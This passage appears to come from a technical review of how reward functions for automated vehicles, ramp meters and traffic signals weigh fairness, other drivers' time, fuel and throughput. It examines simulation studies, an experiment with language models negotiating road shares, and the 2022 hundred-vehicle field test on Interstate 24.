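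Research on ramp meters supports this view. *Measuring the Equity and Efficiency of Ramp Meters*, a study of highways around Minneapolis and Saint Paul, found that the most efficient metering method was also the least equitable. In *Balancing Efficiency and Equity of Ramp Meters*, Zhang and Levinson propose instead to minimise a weighted travel time in which the penalty for a ramp delay is not proportional to the delay's length.

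Minnesota also tested the trade-off on real roads by switching off the ramp meters in the Twin Cities area on 16 October 2000. Researchers compared five weeks of traffic before and after. According to Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation*, waits on the ramps fell by an average of 2.31 minutes per vehicle, but the highways carried 9% less traffic and travel times became much less predictable. The evaluation concluded that metering saved time overall, even including the waits on the ramps.

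That saving was not the same for everyone. *Ramp Meters on Trial* (2002) found that on Route 169, metering helped drivers who travelled more than three exits and hurt those on shorter trips. A driver who leaves the highway after two exits has little time to make up for the wait at the entrance.

Other researchers have found that fairness can come with only slightly worse traffic, or even with better traffic. In *Efficiency and Equity Performance of a Coordinated Ramp Metering Algorithm*, Li, Ranjitkar and Zhao optimised a combination of total travel time and the Gini coefficient. In simulation, fairness improved significantly with a small loss of efficiency.

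Riehl and colleagues report gains in both. They started with ALINEA, a standard controller that lets more cars onto the highway when it is emptier than a target level and fewer when it is fuller. They then moved each ramp's admission rate toward those of its neighbours, so that a ramp admitting fewer cars than those nearby would admit more. The table shows results from a simulation of Amsterdam's A10 ring road.

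| Control | Average delay across ramps (s) | Gini | Average delay at the worst ramp (s) | Vehicles that departed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 283 | 0.264 | 550 | 44,994 |
| ALINEA | 179 | 0.235 | 330 | 44,812 |
| New method, one neighbour each side | 157 | 0.199 | 272 | 43,749 |
| New method, three neighbours each side | 125 | 0.189 | 259 | 40,798 |

The version with three neighbours has the best delay results, but about 4,200 fewer vehicles (9%) departed than with no control, so it is hard to accept Riehl and colleagues' description of throughput as preserved. If those cars were still waiting to enter, the averages leave out their delay. The version with one neighbour is more convincing because it improved every fairness measure in the table, and only about 2% fewer vehicles departed than with ALINEA.

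The best evidence for a gain in throughput comes from traffic signals. *FairSCOSCA* (Riehl, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) modifies a controller based on two systems that many cities use. The original controller gives more green time to the approach with the heaviest use. The modified version reduces that extra time when drivers on other approaches have built up long waits. Across 20 simulations of a main road in Esslingen, Germany, it let 2.8% more vehicles through.

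The effect on fairness is less clear. In one set of results, delays fell by 17 seconds for cars from the main road and 9 seconds for cars from side roads, which widened the gap between the two groups. In another set, average delays rose slightly for both groups. The paper does not explain why the two sets of results differ.

These findings are compatible with a trade-off between equality and throughput. No fairness term can raise throughput above the maximum, but few controllers reach it. The original signals in Esslingen ignored waiting times, and the earlier reward in Colorado Springs covered only a car's own queue. Both left throughput below the maximum, and information about other drivers' waits could help the controller raise it. Once a controller is close to the maximum, making waits still more equal is more likely to reduce throughput.

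### Human drivers as a separate group

Most of these studies compare roads or approaches. In mixed autonomy, a policy could also favour controlled cars over human-driven ones. Sekar and Nezamoddini (2025), in *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments*, address this with a fairness cost for a learned controller of signals and lanes:

$$F = \frac{\lvert \bar d_{\text{human}} - \bar d_{\text{auto}} \rvert}{\max(\bar d_{\text{human}},\, \bar d_{\text{auto}})}$$

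where the two terms are the average delays of human-driven and automated cars. If human drivers wait 30 seconds on average and automated cars wait 20, the cost is 0.33.

The paper's controller reduced delays by 6.9% for human drivers and 15.9% for automated cars compared with another learned controller. Because automated cars gained more, the ratio of human to automated delay rose by 11.2%. The abstract nevertheless describes as fairer a ratio of 1.59, which means that human drivers wait 59% longer than automated cars.

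Sekar and Nezamoddini's fairness cost cannot exceed 1, yet they interpret values below 1 as a sign of good performance. Their delay costs were generally between 7 and 12 and their safety costs between about 19 and 62, so the fairness cost could not have much influence unless its weight was very large. The largest weight they considered was 1. The reward in their published training procedure also leaves out fairness and lists only delay, throughput and safety.

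Some of the difference may come from the cars themselves. The simulated automated cars keep a time gap of 0.8 seconds and the simulated human drivers keep 1.5 seconds, so automated cars could clear an intersection faster even if the controller treated both groups alike.

### A fixed limit on waiting

A designer can also set a rule that applies whatever the reward is. *Unsignalized Intersection Management Strategy for Mixed Autonomy Traffic Streams* (2022) gives vehicles priority in the order they reach the intersection. This stops later arrivals from repeatedly going ahead of a side-street car, but the controller loses some freedom to send cars through in efficient groups. As an exception, cars stuck behind a broken-down vehicle move to the end of the order.

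Minnesota now limits waits at its ramp meters to four minutes, according to the Star Tribune's *Early adopter*. When the state brought the meters back after the 2000 shutdown, it at first ran them only four hours a day and let cars through faster. The U.S. Department of Transportation reports that traffic and safety did not return to their earlier levels during this period. But the share of commuters who wanted to remove the meters completely fell from 21% to about 14%, which the department attributes to the shorter waits.

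## How much weight should a controlled car give to other drivers?

A limit on waiting rules out the worst treatment of other drivers, but it doesn't settle how much time a controlled car's passengers should give up for everyone else. A selfish reward counts only the car's own trip, an altruistic reward counts only other people's trips or the average for everyone, and a social reward mixes the two. At a merge, for example, Cui and colleagues got their best results by putting 10% or 20% of the weight on everyone's speed.

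### An angle between selfish and altruistic

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how much a person values other people's gains compared with their own. They draw it as an angle on a ring, which *RACE-SM* (2024), a study of merging, traces to Griesinger and colleagues. Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, use the angle $\varphi$ to set a controlled car's reward:

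$$R = r_{\text{own}}\cos\varphi + r_{\text{others}}\sin\varphi$$

At 0°, only the car's own result counts. At 45°, its own result and other drivers' results have equal weight, and at 90°, only other drivers' results count. Below 0°, the car would earn reward from other drivers' losses.

Suppose a controlled car is travelling at 20 m/s when a human driver needs to merge in front of it. Each car's reward is the distance it covers in the next ten seconds.

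| Controlled car's action | Its own distance, m | Merging driver's distance, m | Reward at 0° | Reward at 45° | Reward at 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | 200 | 60 | 200 | 184 | 60 |
| Slows briefly | 170 | 160 | 170 | 233 | 160 |
| Brakes hard | 50 | 180 | 50 | 163 | 180 |

The selfish car keeps its speed, the 45° car slows briefly, and the altruistic car brakes hard, losing another 120 metres to give the merging driver 20 more. The exact angle matters little here, because slowing briefly scores highest anywhere between about 17° and 81°.

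Hard braking scores highest at 90° only because the example leaves out the traffic behind. If one driver behind the controlled car has to match its speed, slowing briefly scores highest at 90° too. An altruistic reward can therefore do harm if it leaves out some of the people affected.

The weight a given angle puts on other drivers also depends on whether $r_{\text{others}}$ is a sum or an average. With 20 other drivers, a car at 45° gives its own reward as much weight as each driver's if $r_{\text{others}}$ is the sum, and as much as all 20 drivers' combined if it is the average. Toghi and colleagues use a sum but give nearby drivers more weight. If the weight is inversely proportional to distance, a driver 50 metres away counts a fifth as much as one 10 metres away. Drivers far back in a wave of braking would then hardly affect the reward of the car that started it.

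### Making room for a merging driver

Toghi and colleagues simulated a highway with four controlled cars and 20 human drivers, one of whom was trying to merge from a ramp. No vehicle could stop, so the merging driver would hit the barrier at the end of the ramp if the merge failed. The researchers designed the situation so that the driver could merge safely only if all four controlled cars helped.

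The merge failed in most runs when the controlled cars were selfish, in 74.4% when only one of the four also valued other drivers' results, and in 12.2% when all four did. Human drivers and controlled cars both travelled further on average with this social reward than with the selfish one, although part of the gain probably comes from fewer crashes.

Toghi and colleagues describe a run in which a "guide" car slowed down, holding back the traffic behind it, and changed lanes to open a space. The other controlled cars accelerated to make room, which used more energy and lowered their reward. The drivers behind the guide car also lost some time. The researchers raise this objection and answer that average distances rose for both groups. That is a good answer for the group as a whole, but the average could rise even if the drivers directly behind were worse off.

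The reward also includes a bonus for a successful merge, and this bonus has about ten times as much influence as the other terms. It is part of $r_{\text{others}}$, so a selfish car never receives it. The experiment therefore mostly tests the effect of the merge bonus, and is weaker evidence that valuing other drivers' speed would be enough to make a car help.

Toghi and colleagues trained cars at many angles and chose the one with the fewest crashes and failed merges, which lay between the two extremes. That angle is the best for that one merge, but they did not separately account for the time the controlled cars' passengers lost.

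Their simulated human drivers were also cautious. Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, therefore used several kinds of driver, from aggressive ones who keep a half-second gap to conservative ones who keep a three-second gap. They also added highway exits and a safety rule that replaces actions likely to cause a collision. *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (2022) describes how, among aggressive drivers, the guide car has to slow down and hold them back so that another vehicle can merge or exit safely.

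### When selfish cars leave room for others

Self-interest doesn't always hurt other drivers. Chen, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, trained controlled cars with a simple reward:

$$r = w_{\text{speed}}\,v - w_{\text{change}}\,c$$

Here $v$ is the car's own speed, $c$ is 1 if it changes lanes and 0 otherwise, and the two $w$ terms are weights. On a simulated ring with three lanes, the controlled cars learned to change lanes less often and to travel in groups, mostly in the middle and left lanes. More human drivers moved to the right lane. The highest flow rose by 90 to 130 vehicles per hour per lane, with the largest gain when half the cars were controlled.

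Chen and colleagues call it collective rationality when drivers pursue their own interests and still reach an outcome that is better than the original for some and no worse for anyone.

The gain depends on the assumed gaps between vehicles. Simulated human drivers kept at least 1.5 seconds behind any vehicle, while controlled cars kept 1.25 seconds behind a human driver and 1 second behind another controlled car. If half the cars are controlled and they mix at random, the average gap is about 1.31 seconds. If controlled cars follow only one another, it falls to 1.25 seconds. Ignoring car length, this raises lane capacity from about 2,743 to 2,880 vehicles per hour, a gain similar to the one in the simulation. If controlled cars kept the same gap behind every vehicle, grouping them would save no space.

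The ring also has no ramps, so a controlled car never faces the choice in Toghi and colleagues' experiment between keeping its own speed and letting someone merge. All the controlled cars belonged to one company and shared one policy, but cars from competing companies might not group together. Chen and colleagues left out fully congested traffic because their theory predicts little chance of a shared benefit there. Their reward also gives some weight to other drivers, since its lane-change penalty is meant partly to limit disturbance to nearby traffic.

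The phrase "benefits all drivers" is also slightly too strong. The result holds in all 12 traffic conditions only if a drop of up to 4% in a group's average speed, or about 1.5 mph, doesn't count as making that group worse off. Human drivers' average speed fell by no more than 1%, so only the controlled cars had larger losses.

Chen and colleagues fitted a theoretical bargaining model to the simulated speeds and estimated that human drivers received about 65% of the road space saved. They suggest that passengers in automated cars may want less of this space because they already have other benefits, such as free time. But the cars' reward doesn't include free time, so this can't explain what the cars learned.

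### Two language models bargain over the road

In November 2026, two of the same researchers replaced the theoretical bargaining with a conversation between language models. In *Sharing the Road* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), one copy of Gemma 3 12B, a small language model, represented automated vehicles and another represented human-driven ones. Each copy proposed a share of the road for its group, and the two had up to five rounds to make proposals that totaled no more than the whole road.

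The researchers ran 1,080 trials with different traffic densities and instructions. The table shows results from trials in which the models also received facts about traffic flow and safety.

| Instructions | Trials ending in agreement |
|---|---|
| Both aggressive | 31.85% |
| Human side fair, automated side aggressive | 54.81% |
| Automated side fair, human side aggressive | 83.70% |
| Both fair | 99.26% |

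Fair negotiators reached agreement more often than aggressive ones but left more of the road unclaimed. About 73% of agreements between fair negotiators met the researchers' standard for using the road fully, compared with 98% between aggressive negotiators.

These results provide almost no evidence about real drivers. The researchers told the models to be aggressive or fair, so the agreement rates mainly measure how one model follows those instructions. The experiment didn't simulate the cars' movement, and real drivers don't bargain for a percentage of the road. Zhou and colleagues say they don't mean to suggest that vehicles would negotiate this way.

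Even the difference between the two middle rows may come from the wording of the prompts. When the human side was fair, the automated side was told to take as much road as possible "even if this harms Human-driven Vehicles". When the roles were reversed, the human side was told only to reduce the other group's share. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the effect of fairness depends on which group shows it, but they would need to repeat the trials with matching prompts to establish that.

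### Sending controlled cars the long way round

A controlled car's choice of route can also affect other people's trips. Lazar, Bıyık and colleagues (2019), in *Learning How to Dynamically Route Autonomous Vehicles on Shared Roads*, trained a central controller to choose routes for automated cars while simulated human drivers looked for the fastest route. The controller's penalty in each one-minute step was the number of cars in the system, including those waiting to enter, so holding cars outside brought no advantage.

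The human drivers moved gradually toward faster routes. If $p_k$ is the share of drivers choosing route $k$ and $\ell_k$ is its estimated travel time, the next share is

$$p_k' = \frac{p_k\,e^{-\eta \ell_k}}{\sum_{m} p_m\,e^{-\eta \ell_m}}$$

where the sum covers all routes. The researchers set $\eta$, which controls how quickly people switch, to 0.5. If drivers split evenly between routes of 15 and 17 minutes, about 73% choose the faster one at the next step. By making a route busier or emptier, the controller can change how many people take it.

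One test modelled three routes from downtown Los Angeles to the San Fernando Valley, which would take about 15, 16 and 20 minutes on empty roads. When every car chose its route selfishly, few took the longest one until an accident or congestion had slowed the others, and the queue of cars waiting to enter kept growing. The trained controller, which controlled 60% of the cars, made better use of the longest route and kept the queue stable.

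Passengers sent on a longer route may still arrive sooner than if they had waited in a queue that kept growing. But in the best steady state that Lazar and colleagues calculate, the human drivers' routes all take the same time, while some controlled cars may take slower routes. The result also depends on controlled cars keeping a one-second gap while human drivers keep a two-second gap. When 40% or 50% of the cars were controlled, the roads could not carry all the traffic, and the queue grew even with the best routing.

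### Six rewards, from selfish to malicious

In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) tested how much the routing reward matters. They simulated 1,200 drivers in Csömör, a small Hungarian town, and replaced 377 of them with controlled cars. Each car chose among three routes. The table shows the percentage of travel time saved, averaged over three runs. A negative number means trips took longer.

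| Reward | Goal | Controlled cars | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Shorten own trip | 4.57 | −0.70 | 0.96 |
| Social | Shorten own trip and everyone's average | 4.21 | −0.66 | 0.87 |
| Collaborative | Shorten own trip and controlled cars' average | 4.28 | −0.71 | 0.86 |
| Competitive | Shorten own trip, lengthen human drivers' | 4.59 | −0.75 | 0.93 |
| Altruistic | Shorten everyone's average | −23.06 | 0.27 | −7.06 |
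| Malicious | Lengthen human drivers' trips | −36.29 | −5.43 | −15.12 |

The four rewards that gave weight to the car's own trip had nearly the same effect. Human drivers lost about 0.7% whether the controlled cars were competing with them or trying to help everyone.

The altruistic result reflects a failure of training, so it doesn't show that altruism requires a large sacrifice for a small benefit. The altruistic cars' goal was to shorten the average trip, but the selfish cars did that better. The algorithm therefore missed a better policy for the altruistic reward. As with the shared reward at the bottleneck, each car probably got little information about whether it had chosen well.

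The averages also don't show the differences between human drivers. Depending on their starting point and destination, some had longer trips, some saw no change, and some saved time.

### Charging a car for the delay it causes

In October 2026, some of the same researchers tried a more precise social reward. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, calculate how much each controlled car delays everyone else. They simulate a day's traffic, then run it again without that car:

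$$r_i = -t_i - \beta\, m_i, \qquad m_i = \sum_{j \ne i}\bigl(t_j - t_j^{\text{without } i}\bigr)$$

Here $t_i$ is the car's own travel time, $m_i$ is the total delay it causes (economists call this its marginal cost), and $\beta$ is the weight on that delay. Suppose a short cut saves a car 30 seconds but delays 100 other drivers by 5 seconds each. The car takes the short cut if $\beta = 0$, but if $\beta = 0.1$, the 500 seconds of delay count as 50, which is more than the 30 it would save, so it takes the longer route.

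The tests used the road networks of Ingolstadt in Germany and Provins in France. In Ingolstadt, with 40% of vehicles controlled, selfish routing made human drivers' trips 1.66% longer than before the controlled cars arrived. With $\beta = 0.1$, the increase was 1.06%. The saving across all vehicles rose from 0.50% to 0.88%.

Controlled cars' savings rose too, from 3.74% to 3.79%, but the standard deviation between runs was about 0.7 percentage points. Giving other drivers this small weight probably did not reduce the controlled cars' savings much, but the difference is too small to conclude that it increased them. Human drivers were still worse off than before.

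Raising $\beta$ to 0.2 helped human drivers by only another 0.1 percentage points, while controlled cars lost 1.3 and traffic as a whole lost 0.5. This is surprising, because a larger $\beta$ should bring a car's reward closer to the interests of everyone. At $\beta = 1$, the reward is the total travel time without the car minus the total with it. The car's route affects only the second total, so its best route is the one that minimises everyone's total travel time. Yet in Provins, $\beta = 1$ made traffic as a whole worse.

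The problem must therefore be in the learning, as with the altruistic cars in Csömör. A learning algorithm can easily connect a car's own travel time with its choice of route, but the total delay across hundreds of other trips probably varies for many reasons unrelated to that choice. A small social weight may work best because current algorithms can learn from it, so its success doesn't show how much other people's time is worth.

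The social reward can also make some controlled cars slower while others get faster. Calculating every car's marginal cost in Ingolstadt took about 4.1 million extra simulations, so the researchers tried using the social reward only for the cars whose routes most affected total travel time. When they applied it to the top 10%, those cars' trips took 0.18% longer than before automation, while the remaining controlled cars' trips took 4.21% less time.

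### Does steering drivers need their consent?

These methods influence people who never agreed to take part. *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (2021), an earlier paper on merging, says that controlled cars must, when necessary, "shape the behavior of human drivers around them". Lazar and colleagues assume that a city would work with a fleet owner, which doesn't require the human drivers to agree.

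Asking every driver for consent would be impractical, and one person arguably shouldn't be able to veto a change that shortens most trips. Drivers already affect one another whenever they choose a road. Cities also steer traffic deliberately with signals and ramp meters, but drivers can see these, and a public authority is accountable for them. Minnesota, for example, shortened the waits at its ramp meters when it brought them back.

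A private fleet could steer traffic without anyone noticing. A driver behind a guide car can't tell whether it is slowing for a hazard, for a merging car or to keep people off the road. In Csömör, the malicious cars caused harm just by choosing routes. More of them took the longest route, probably because its traffic had priority at a junction and could hold up cars on the other routes. *RouteRL* (2025), a software package for this kind of research, includes all six rewards as standard options.

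The case for requiring permission is also stronger when a car physically holds people back than when it only influences their choice of route. In Lazar and colleagues' work, human drivers can still pick whichever route seems fastest, while someone stuck behind a guide car may have no alternative.

Public approval seems a reasonable substitute for individual consent, provided the authority knows what the reward counts and can check how human drivers' travel times change. It would need those times for each origin and destination, since an average could hide longer trips for some drivers. Passengers in the controlled cars can consent individually, because a company can ask them before the trip whether they will accept a slower route to help other people.

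## What reward was used on a real highway, and what happened there?

Researchers who put controlled cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville rewarded them mainly for saving fuel. The reward had no term for travel time or outflow, so a car could in principle earn a high reward by holding up the traffic behind it. To guard against this, the researchers limited the gap in front of the car, partly through the reward and partly with fixed rules.

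### Fuel, smoothness and gaps

Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller for this highway and published the weights in its reward:

$$r_t = -\,0.06\,\frac{1}{25}\sum_{i=1}^{25}E_i \;-\; 0.02\,a^2 \;-\; 0.6\,\mathbb{I}\bigl(h \notin [h_{\min}, h_{\max}]\bigr) \;-\; 0.005\,\frac{h}{v}\,\mathbb{I}(h>10,\; v>1)$$

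Here $E_i$ is the rate at which car $i$ burns fuel. Car 1 is the controlled car, and the 24 cars behind it have simulated human drivers. The controlled car has acceleration $a$, speed $v$ in m/s, and a gap of $h$ metres to the car ahead. As before, $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when its condition is true.

The first term averages fuel use over all 25 cars, so the controlled car's own fuel makes up only about 4% of it. The controlled car can therefore earn a higher reward by burning a little extra fuel to spare the drivers behind it from braking and accelerating. If $E$ is in gallons per hour, as in an earlier paper from the same group, the term subtracts 0.06 from the reward at each step for a line of cars travelling at 30 mph and getting 30 miles per gallon.

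The second term depends only on the controlled car's acceleration. Accelerating at 1 m/s² lowers the reward by 0.02, and braking at 3 m/s² lowers it by 0.18, three times as much as the fuel term does in that example. Lichtlé and colleagues included this term for comfort and because smooth driving usually saves fuel.

The reward includes the two gap terms because a car can save fuel and avoid accelerating by stopping, or by keeping an unreasonably large or small gap. On the simulated single lane, stopping would also hold up the 24 cars behind, and the reward would include the fuel they all saved.

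The reward measures fuel per second, but drivers care about fuel per mile. In the earlier paper, *From Sim to Real*, Lichtlé, Vinitsky and colleagues (2023) point out that using the least fuel and getting the most miles per gallon are the same goal if every run covers a fixed distance. But their training runs lasted a fixed time, as did the 50-second runs in the later work. If the leader drives 500 metres in 50 seconds and the controlled car's gap grows from 20 to 120 metres, the controlled car covers only 400 metres, and it burns less fuel partly because it drove a shorter distance.

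The gap terms limit both this and delay. At 10 m/s, a car that keeps a gap of 120 metres instead of 30 delays itself and everyone behind it by 9 seconds. The wider gap raises the time-gap penalty from 0.015 to 0.06 per step, which equals the fuel penalty in the example.

### What the designers fixed by rule

The time-gap penalty disappears when the car slows to 1 m/s or less, so it can't prevent a car from stopping. A fixed rule does that. Whatever the policy chooses, the car accelerates at 1.5 m/s² if the gap reaches an upper limit and brakes at 3 m/s² if it falls to a lower one:

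$$h_{\max} = \max(120,\; 6v), \qquad h_{\min} = 6\left[\left(1+\tfrac{4}{30}\right)v + 1 - v_{\text{lead}}\right]$$

The lower limit keeps the car at least six seconds from a collision, calculated as if the car were moving slightly faster than it is, to add a safety margin. The table gives both limits for when the two cars travel at the same speed.

| Speed, m/s | Car must brake at or below | Car must accelerate at or above | Upper limit as a time gap |
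|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 m | 120 m | 24 s |
| 10 | 14 m | 120 m | 12 s |
| 20 | 22 m | 120 m | 6 s |
| 30 | 30 m | 180 m | 6 s |

A car that stops 20 metres behind a leader travelling at 10 m/s has to start moving again after ten seconds. The penalty of 0.6 per step outside the permitted range discourages the policy from relying on these rules.

The upper limit on the gap is lenient in slow traffic. The paper describes the limit as 120 metres or six seconds, but its formula uses whichever is larger, which allows a 24-second gap at 5 m/s. Lichtlé and colleagues found that a higher limit saved more fuel but usually reduced throughput, so in choosing the limit, the designers decided how much throughput to give up to save fuel.

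*From Sim to Real* describes a side effect of gap penalties. The fuel term in its reward counted only the controlled car's fuel, and the reward subtracted 2 points per step for a gap below 7 metres, above 120 metres or below one second. The policy learned to stay within 120 metres, so its training no longer included larger gaps, and its driving at those gaps gradually got worse. At high speeds, when the car was more than 150 metres behind, it slowly braked and let the gap grow.

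On a real road, such gaps can appear without any mistake by the policy. The car ahead may change lanes, or the radar may lose sight of it on a curve and report a distance of 250 metres. The researchers therefore blended the policy's acceleration, $\pi(s)$, with a fixed acceleration of 0.75 m/s²:

$$a = (1-c)\,\pi(s) + 0.75\,c, \qquad c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(h-120)/10}}$$

The fixed acceleration has a weight of about 12% at 100 metres, 50% at 120 metres and 95% at 150 metres. The researchers also capped the speed at 35 m/s and used a version of FollowerStopper, the rule from the ring experiment, as an outer safety layer. Drivers had instructions to switch the controller off whenever they doubted it.

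### Savings in simulation

Lichtlé and colleagues tested the newer controller by simulating 200 vehicles, 4% of them controlled, behind a car that replayed a real drive on I-24. They had trained the controller on four recorded drives with strong waves and tested it on six others. The table shows the increase in miles per gallon across all the vehicles, compared with human drivers alone.

| Recorded drive | No lane changes | With lane changes |
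|---|---|---|
| 1 (free-flowing traffic) | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 7.0% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| 4 | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 17.1% | 8.4% |
| 6 (many waves) | 20.0% | 15.4% |

On drive 6 with lane changes, miles per gallon rose by 15.4%, which means about 13.3% less fuel for the same distance, though the paper describes this as a fuel saving of over 15%. Without lane changes, the saving on that drive is about 16.6%. The average improvement with lane changes is 9.2%, and only drive 6 exceeds 15%.

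Throughput on drive 6 fell by 5%. The reward doesn't include throughput, so it gives no basis for judging whether using 13% less fuel justifies that loss.

The savings also depend on the simulated drivers. The researchers chose IDM settings that make waves grow at speeds below 18 m/s, so a controlled car has waves to smooth. They calculated fuel use with a formula for a single car model, the Toyota RAV4, on a flat road, although the real highway has a hill.

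### Four cars, then a hundred

*From Sim to Real* describes the first highway test of this approach, in August 2021, with a line of 11 vehicles on I-24. Four of the vehicles were controlled, with human drivers at the front and between the controlled cars. The learned controller drove safely in three runs and kept a gap of about three seconds, close to its behaviour in simulation.

The researchers could not measure fuel savings on the road, so they replayed the recorded traffic in the simulator and compared the controller with a simulated human driver. The controlled car got 8% more miles per gallon, and the cars behind it gained a little. Traffic was not very congested that day, so there were few waves to smooth.

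A much larger test followed in November 2022. The CIRCLES consortium, led by researchers at Berkeley, Vanderbilt, Temple and Rutgers-Camden, put 100 controlled vehicles on I-24 during the morning rush hour. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* that 97 were Nissan Rogues. The other three were Toyotas and Cadillacs.

A controller trained by reinforcement learning ran on 97 of the vehicles, with this reward:

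$$r_t = 1 - c_1a^2 - c_2\,(v - v_{\text{plan}})^2 - \frac{c_3}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E_i - c_4\,\mathbb{I}(h \le h_{\min} \text{ or } h \ge h_{\max})$$

Lee and colleagues do not give the weights. This reward drops the earlier one's time-gap penalty and adds a penalty for departing from a planned speed, $v_{\text{plan}}$. A central server set that speed using reports the cars sent every second and data about three minutes old from the traffic company INRIX.

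The server therefore partly determined how the cars treated other drivers. Its planning methods were designed to save energy and increase throughput. But if it planned too low a speed, the reward would encourage the cars to drive too slowly.

The policy controlled the car less directly than in the earlier simulations. It chose settings for the car's existing adaptive cruise control, and a small computer entered them by electronically imitating presses of the steering-wheel buttons. The cruise control still handled braking and cut-ins. The policy could choose time gaps of roughly 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds and speeds from 20 to 73 mph, but the speed had to be no more than 15 mph below or 5 mph above the car's recent speed. The policy therefore could not make a car stop on an open road, even to save fuel.

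Before the test, the team simulated combinations of two speed planners and 12 vehicle controllers. They compared fuel economy, throughput and average speed in traffic with waves, at a bottleneck and on a free-flowing road. In traffic with waves, for example, they wanted a controller that saved fuel without reducing throughput or speed. The reward did not include throughput, but the team considered it when choosing which controller to use.

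The team also had to keep the experiment from causing a jam. It used two overlapping routes because it expected that sending all 100 vehicles around one loop, as it first considered, would overload an exit ramp and cause a queue that might reach the highway. More than 150 hired drivers took turns driving the vehicles.

### Did the hundred cars save fuel?

Vanderbilt University and the Tennessee Department of Transportation had finished I-24 MOTION, a camera system on this road, a month earlier, according to Piccoli. Its 276 cameras follow every vehicle along about four miles of highway. Lee and colleagues used a model to estimate fuel use from the vehicle movements in these recordings, and did not measure fuel directly.

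They give no figure for the fuel the fleet saved, but write that the vehicles "may still have had some positive contribution". The mathematician Benjamin Seibold had expected more. He said in a Temple University news release issued during the month of the test, *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022), that such vehicles would significantly reduce fuel use, although they would not eliminate congestion.

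One difficulty is that the controllers were active only 38% of the time on 16 November and 78% on 17 November. Hayat and colleagues expected the fleet to make up about 1–3% of traffic. If it did, vehicles with active controllers made up only about 0.4–1.1% on the first day and 0.8–2.3% on the second, compared with 4% in the main simulations.

Lee and colleagues found some signs that the controllers affected fuel use. At about 8:25 on 16 November, fuel use was high on a stretch where all the controllers were off. No similarly large area of high fuel use appeared the next day, when the controllers were active more often.

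The high fuel use could have other explanations. Part of that stretch is uphill, which raises fuel use whoever is driving. The hill was there on both days, but congestion may have differed. Drivers may also have taken over when traffic became difficult, so heavy traffic could explain both the high fuel use and the inactive controllers.

In their other example, a single wave weakened when it met two active vehicles, grew as four inactive ones drove through it, and weakened again when it met several active ones. This is better evidence because the comparison is within one wave on one morning. But the researchers chose this wave after the test, and waves also grow and shrink for other reasons.

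Researchers would get stronger evidence by switching all the controllers on or off at random each day and comparing fuel use, travel times and the number of vehicles that got through. They would need many days, because ordinary traffic varies so much. A later study of the same highway, *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026), uses nine weeks of weekday rush hours from 2024. Data like these could help researchers estimate how many days they would need.

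### One car with a hand-designed controller

The clearest measurement from the 2022 test concerns a single car, whose controller Hayat and colleagues designed from a mathematical model of traffic, without reinforcement learning. The controller calculates three accelerations and uses the lowest. One keeps the car safe if the vehicle ahead brakes hard, another brings the car toward a steady target speed, and the third responds to the vehicle ahead's braking as gently as possible.

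On 16 November, the car met a wave in one of the four lanes. Hayat and colleagues compared the variance of speeds up to 1,400 metres ahead of it with the variance behind it.

| Cars included, distance behind the controlled car | Change in speed variance |
|---|---|
| Up to 200 m | −58% |
| Up to 400 m | −52% |
| Up to 600 m | −52% |
| Up to 800 m | −41% |
| Up to 1,000 m | −22% |
| Up to 1,200 m | −11% |
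| Up to 1,400 m | +5% |

Within 400 metres, the variance in speed fell from 19.6 to 9.4 m²/s², which means the standard deviation fell by 31%, from about 4.4 to 3.1 m/s. In part of the wave, the controlled car and the cars behind it drove steadily while the cars ahead stopped and started. The waves continued in a lane without a controlled car.

The controlled car is the most likely cause of the smoother traffic just behind it, but the result comes from only one wave. Waves began to return about 600 metres behind the car, so smoothing a whole highway would take many such cars. Lower speed variance also does not show that anyone arrived sooner.

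Like the learned controller, the hand-designed one had trouble with large gaps. When the radar lost the car ahead, the controller could assume traffic was still moving at the last speed it had detected. If that speed was too low, the controlled car would drive too slowly and stay too far behind the car ahead for the radar to find it again. Hayat and colleagues fixed this by gradually increasing the assumed gap until the controlled car sped up.

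### Drivers who cut in

On a multi-lane highway, drivers can cut into the gap that a controlled car leaves to absorb braking. Lichtlé and colleagues included these cut-ins in their simulations, basing the chance of one on the size of the gap and the speed of the car ahead, with values fitted to data from I-24.

On drive 5, cut-ins undid some of the smoothing and roughly halved the improvement in miles per gallon, from 17.1% to 8.4%, but they increased it on the two calmest drives. They also improved throughput and recovered some of the lost road capacity, because human drivers used space that the controlled cars had left empty.

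Cut-ins can also delay the people in the controlled car. Suppose the car keeps a three-second gap and another driver moves into the middle of it. To restore the gap, the controlled car must fall back by another 1.5 seconds, and so must everyone behind it. Ten cut-ins would delay each of them by 15 seconds, and a reward based on fuel doesn't include that delay.

The car's response to a cut-in also matters, because hard braking can start a new wave. For vehicles whose acceleration the controller sets directly, Lee and colleagues describe a rule that smooths the response if the cut-in is safe. In one example, another car moved in 65 metres ahead, and the rule prevented an unnecessary sharp brake. In the car Hayat and colleagues tested, a close cut-in could switch the controller off, and the driver then had to rebuild the gap before switching the controller back on.

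None of these tests shows how many extra cut-ins the controlled cars caused. In 2021, the instrumented vehicles could sense only the car ahead, so the researchers could not be sure how many other cars had joined the line. They would also need to compare the controlled cars with ordinary cars that keep the same gap, since drivers may be responding to the gap rather than the automation.

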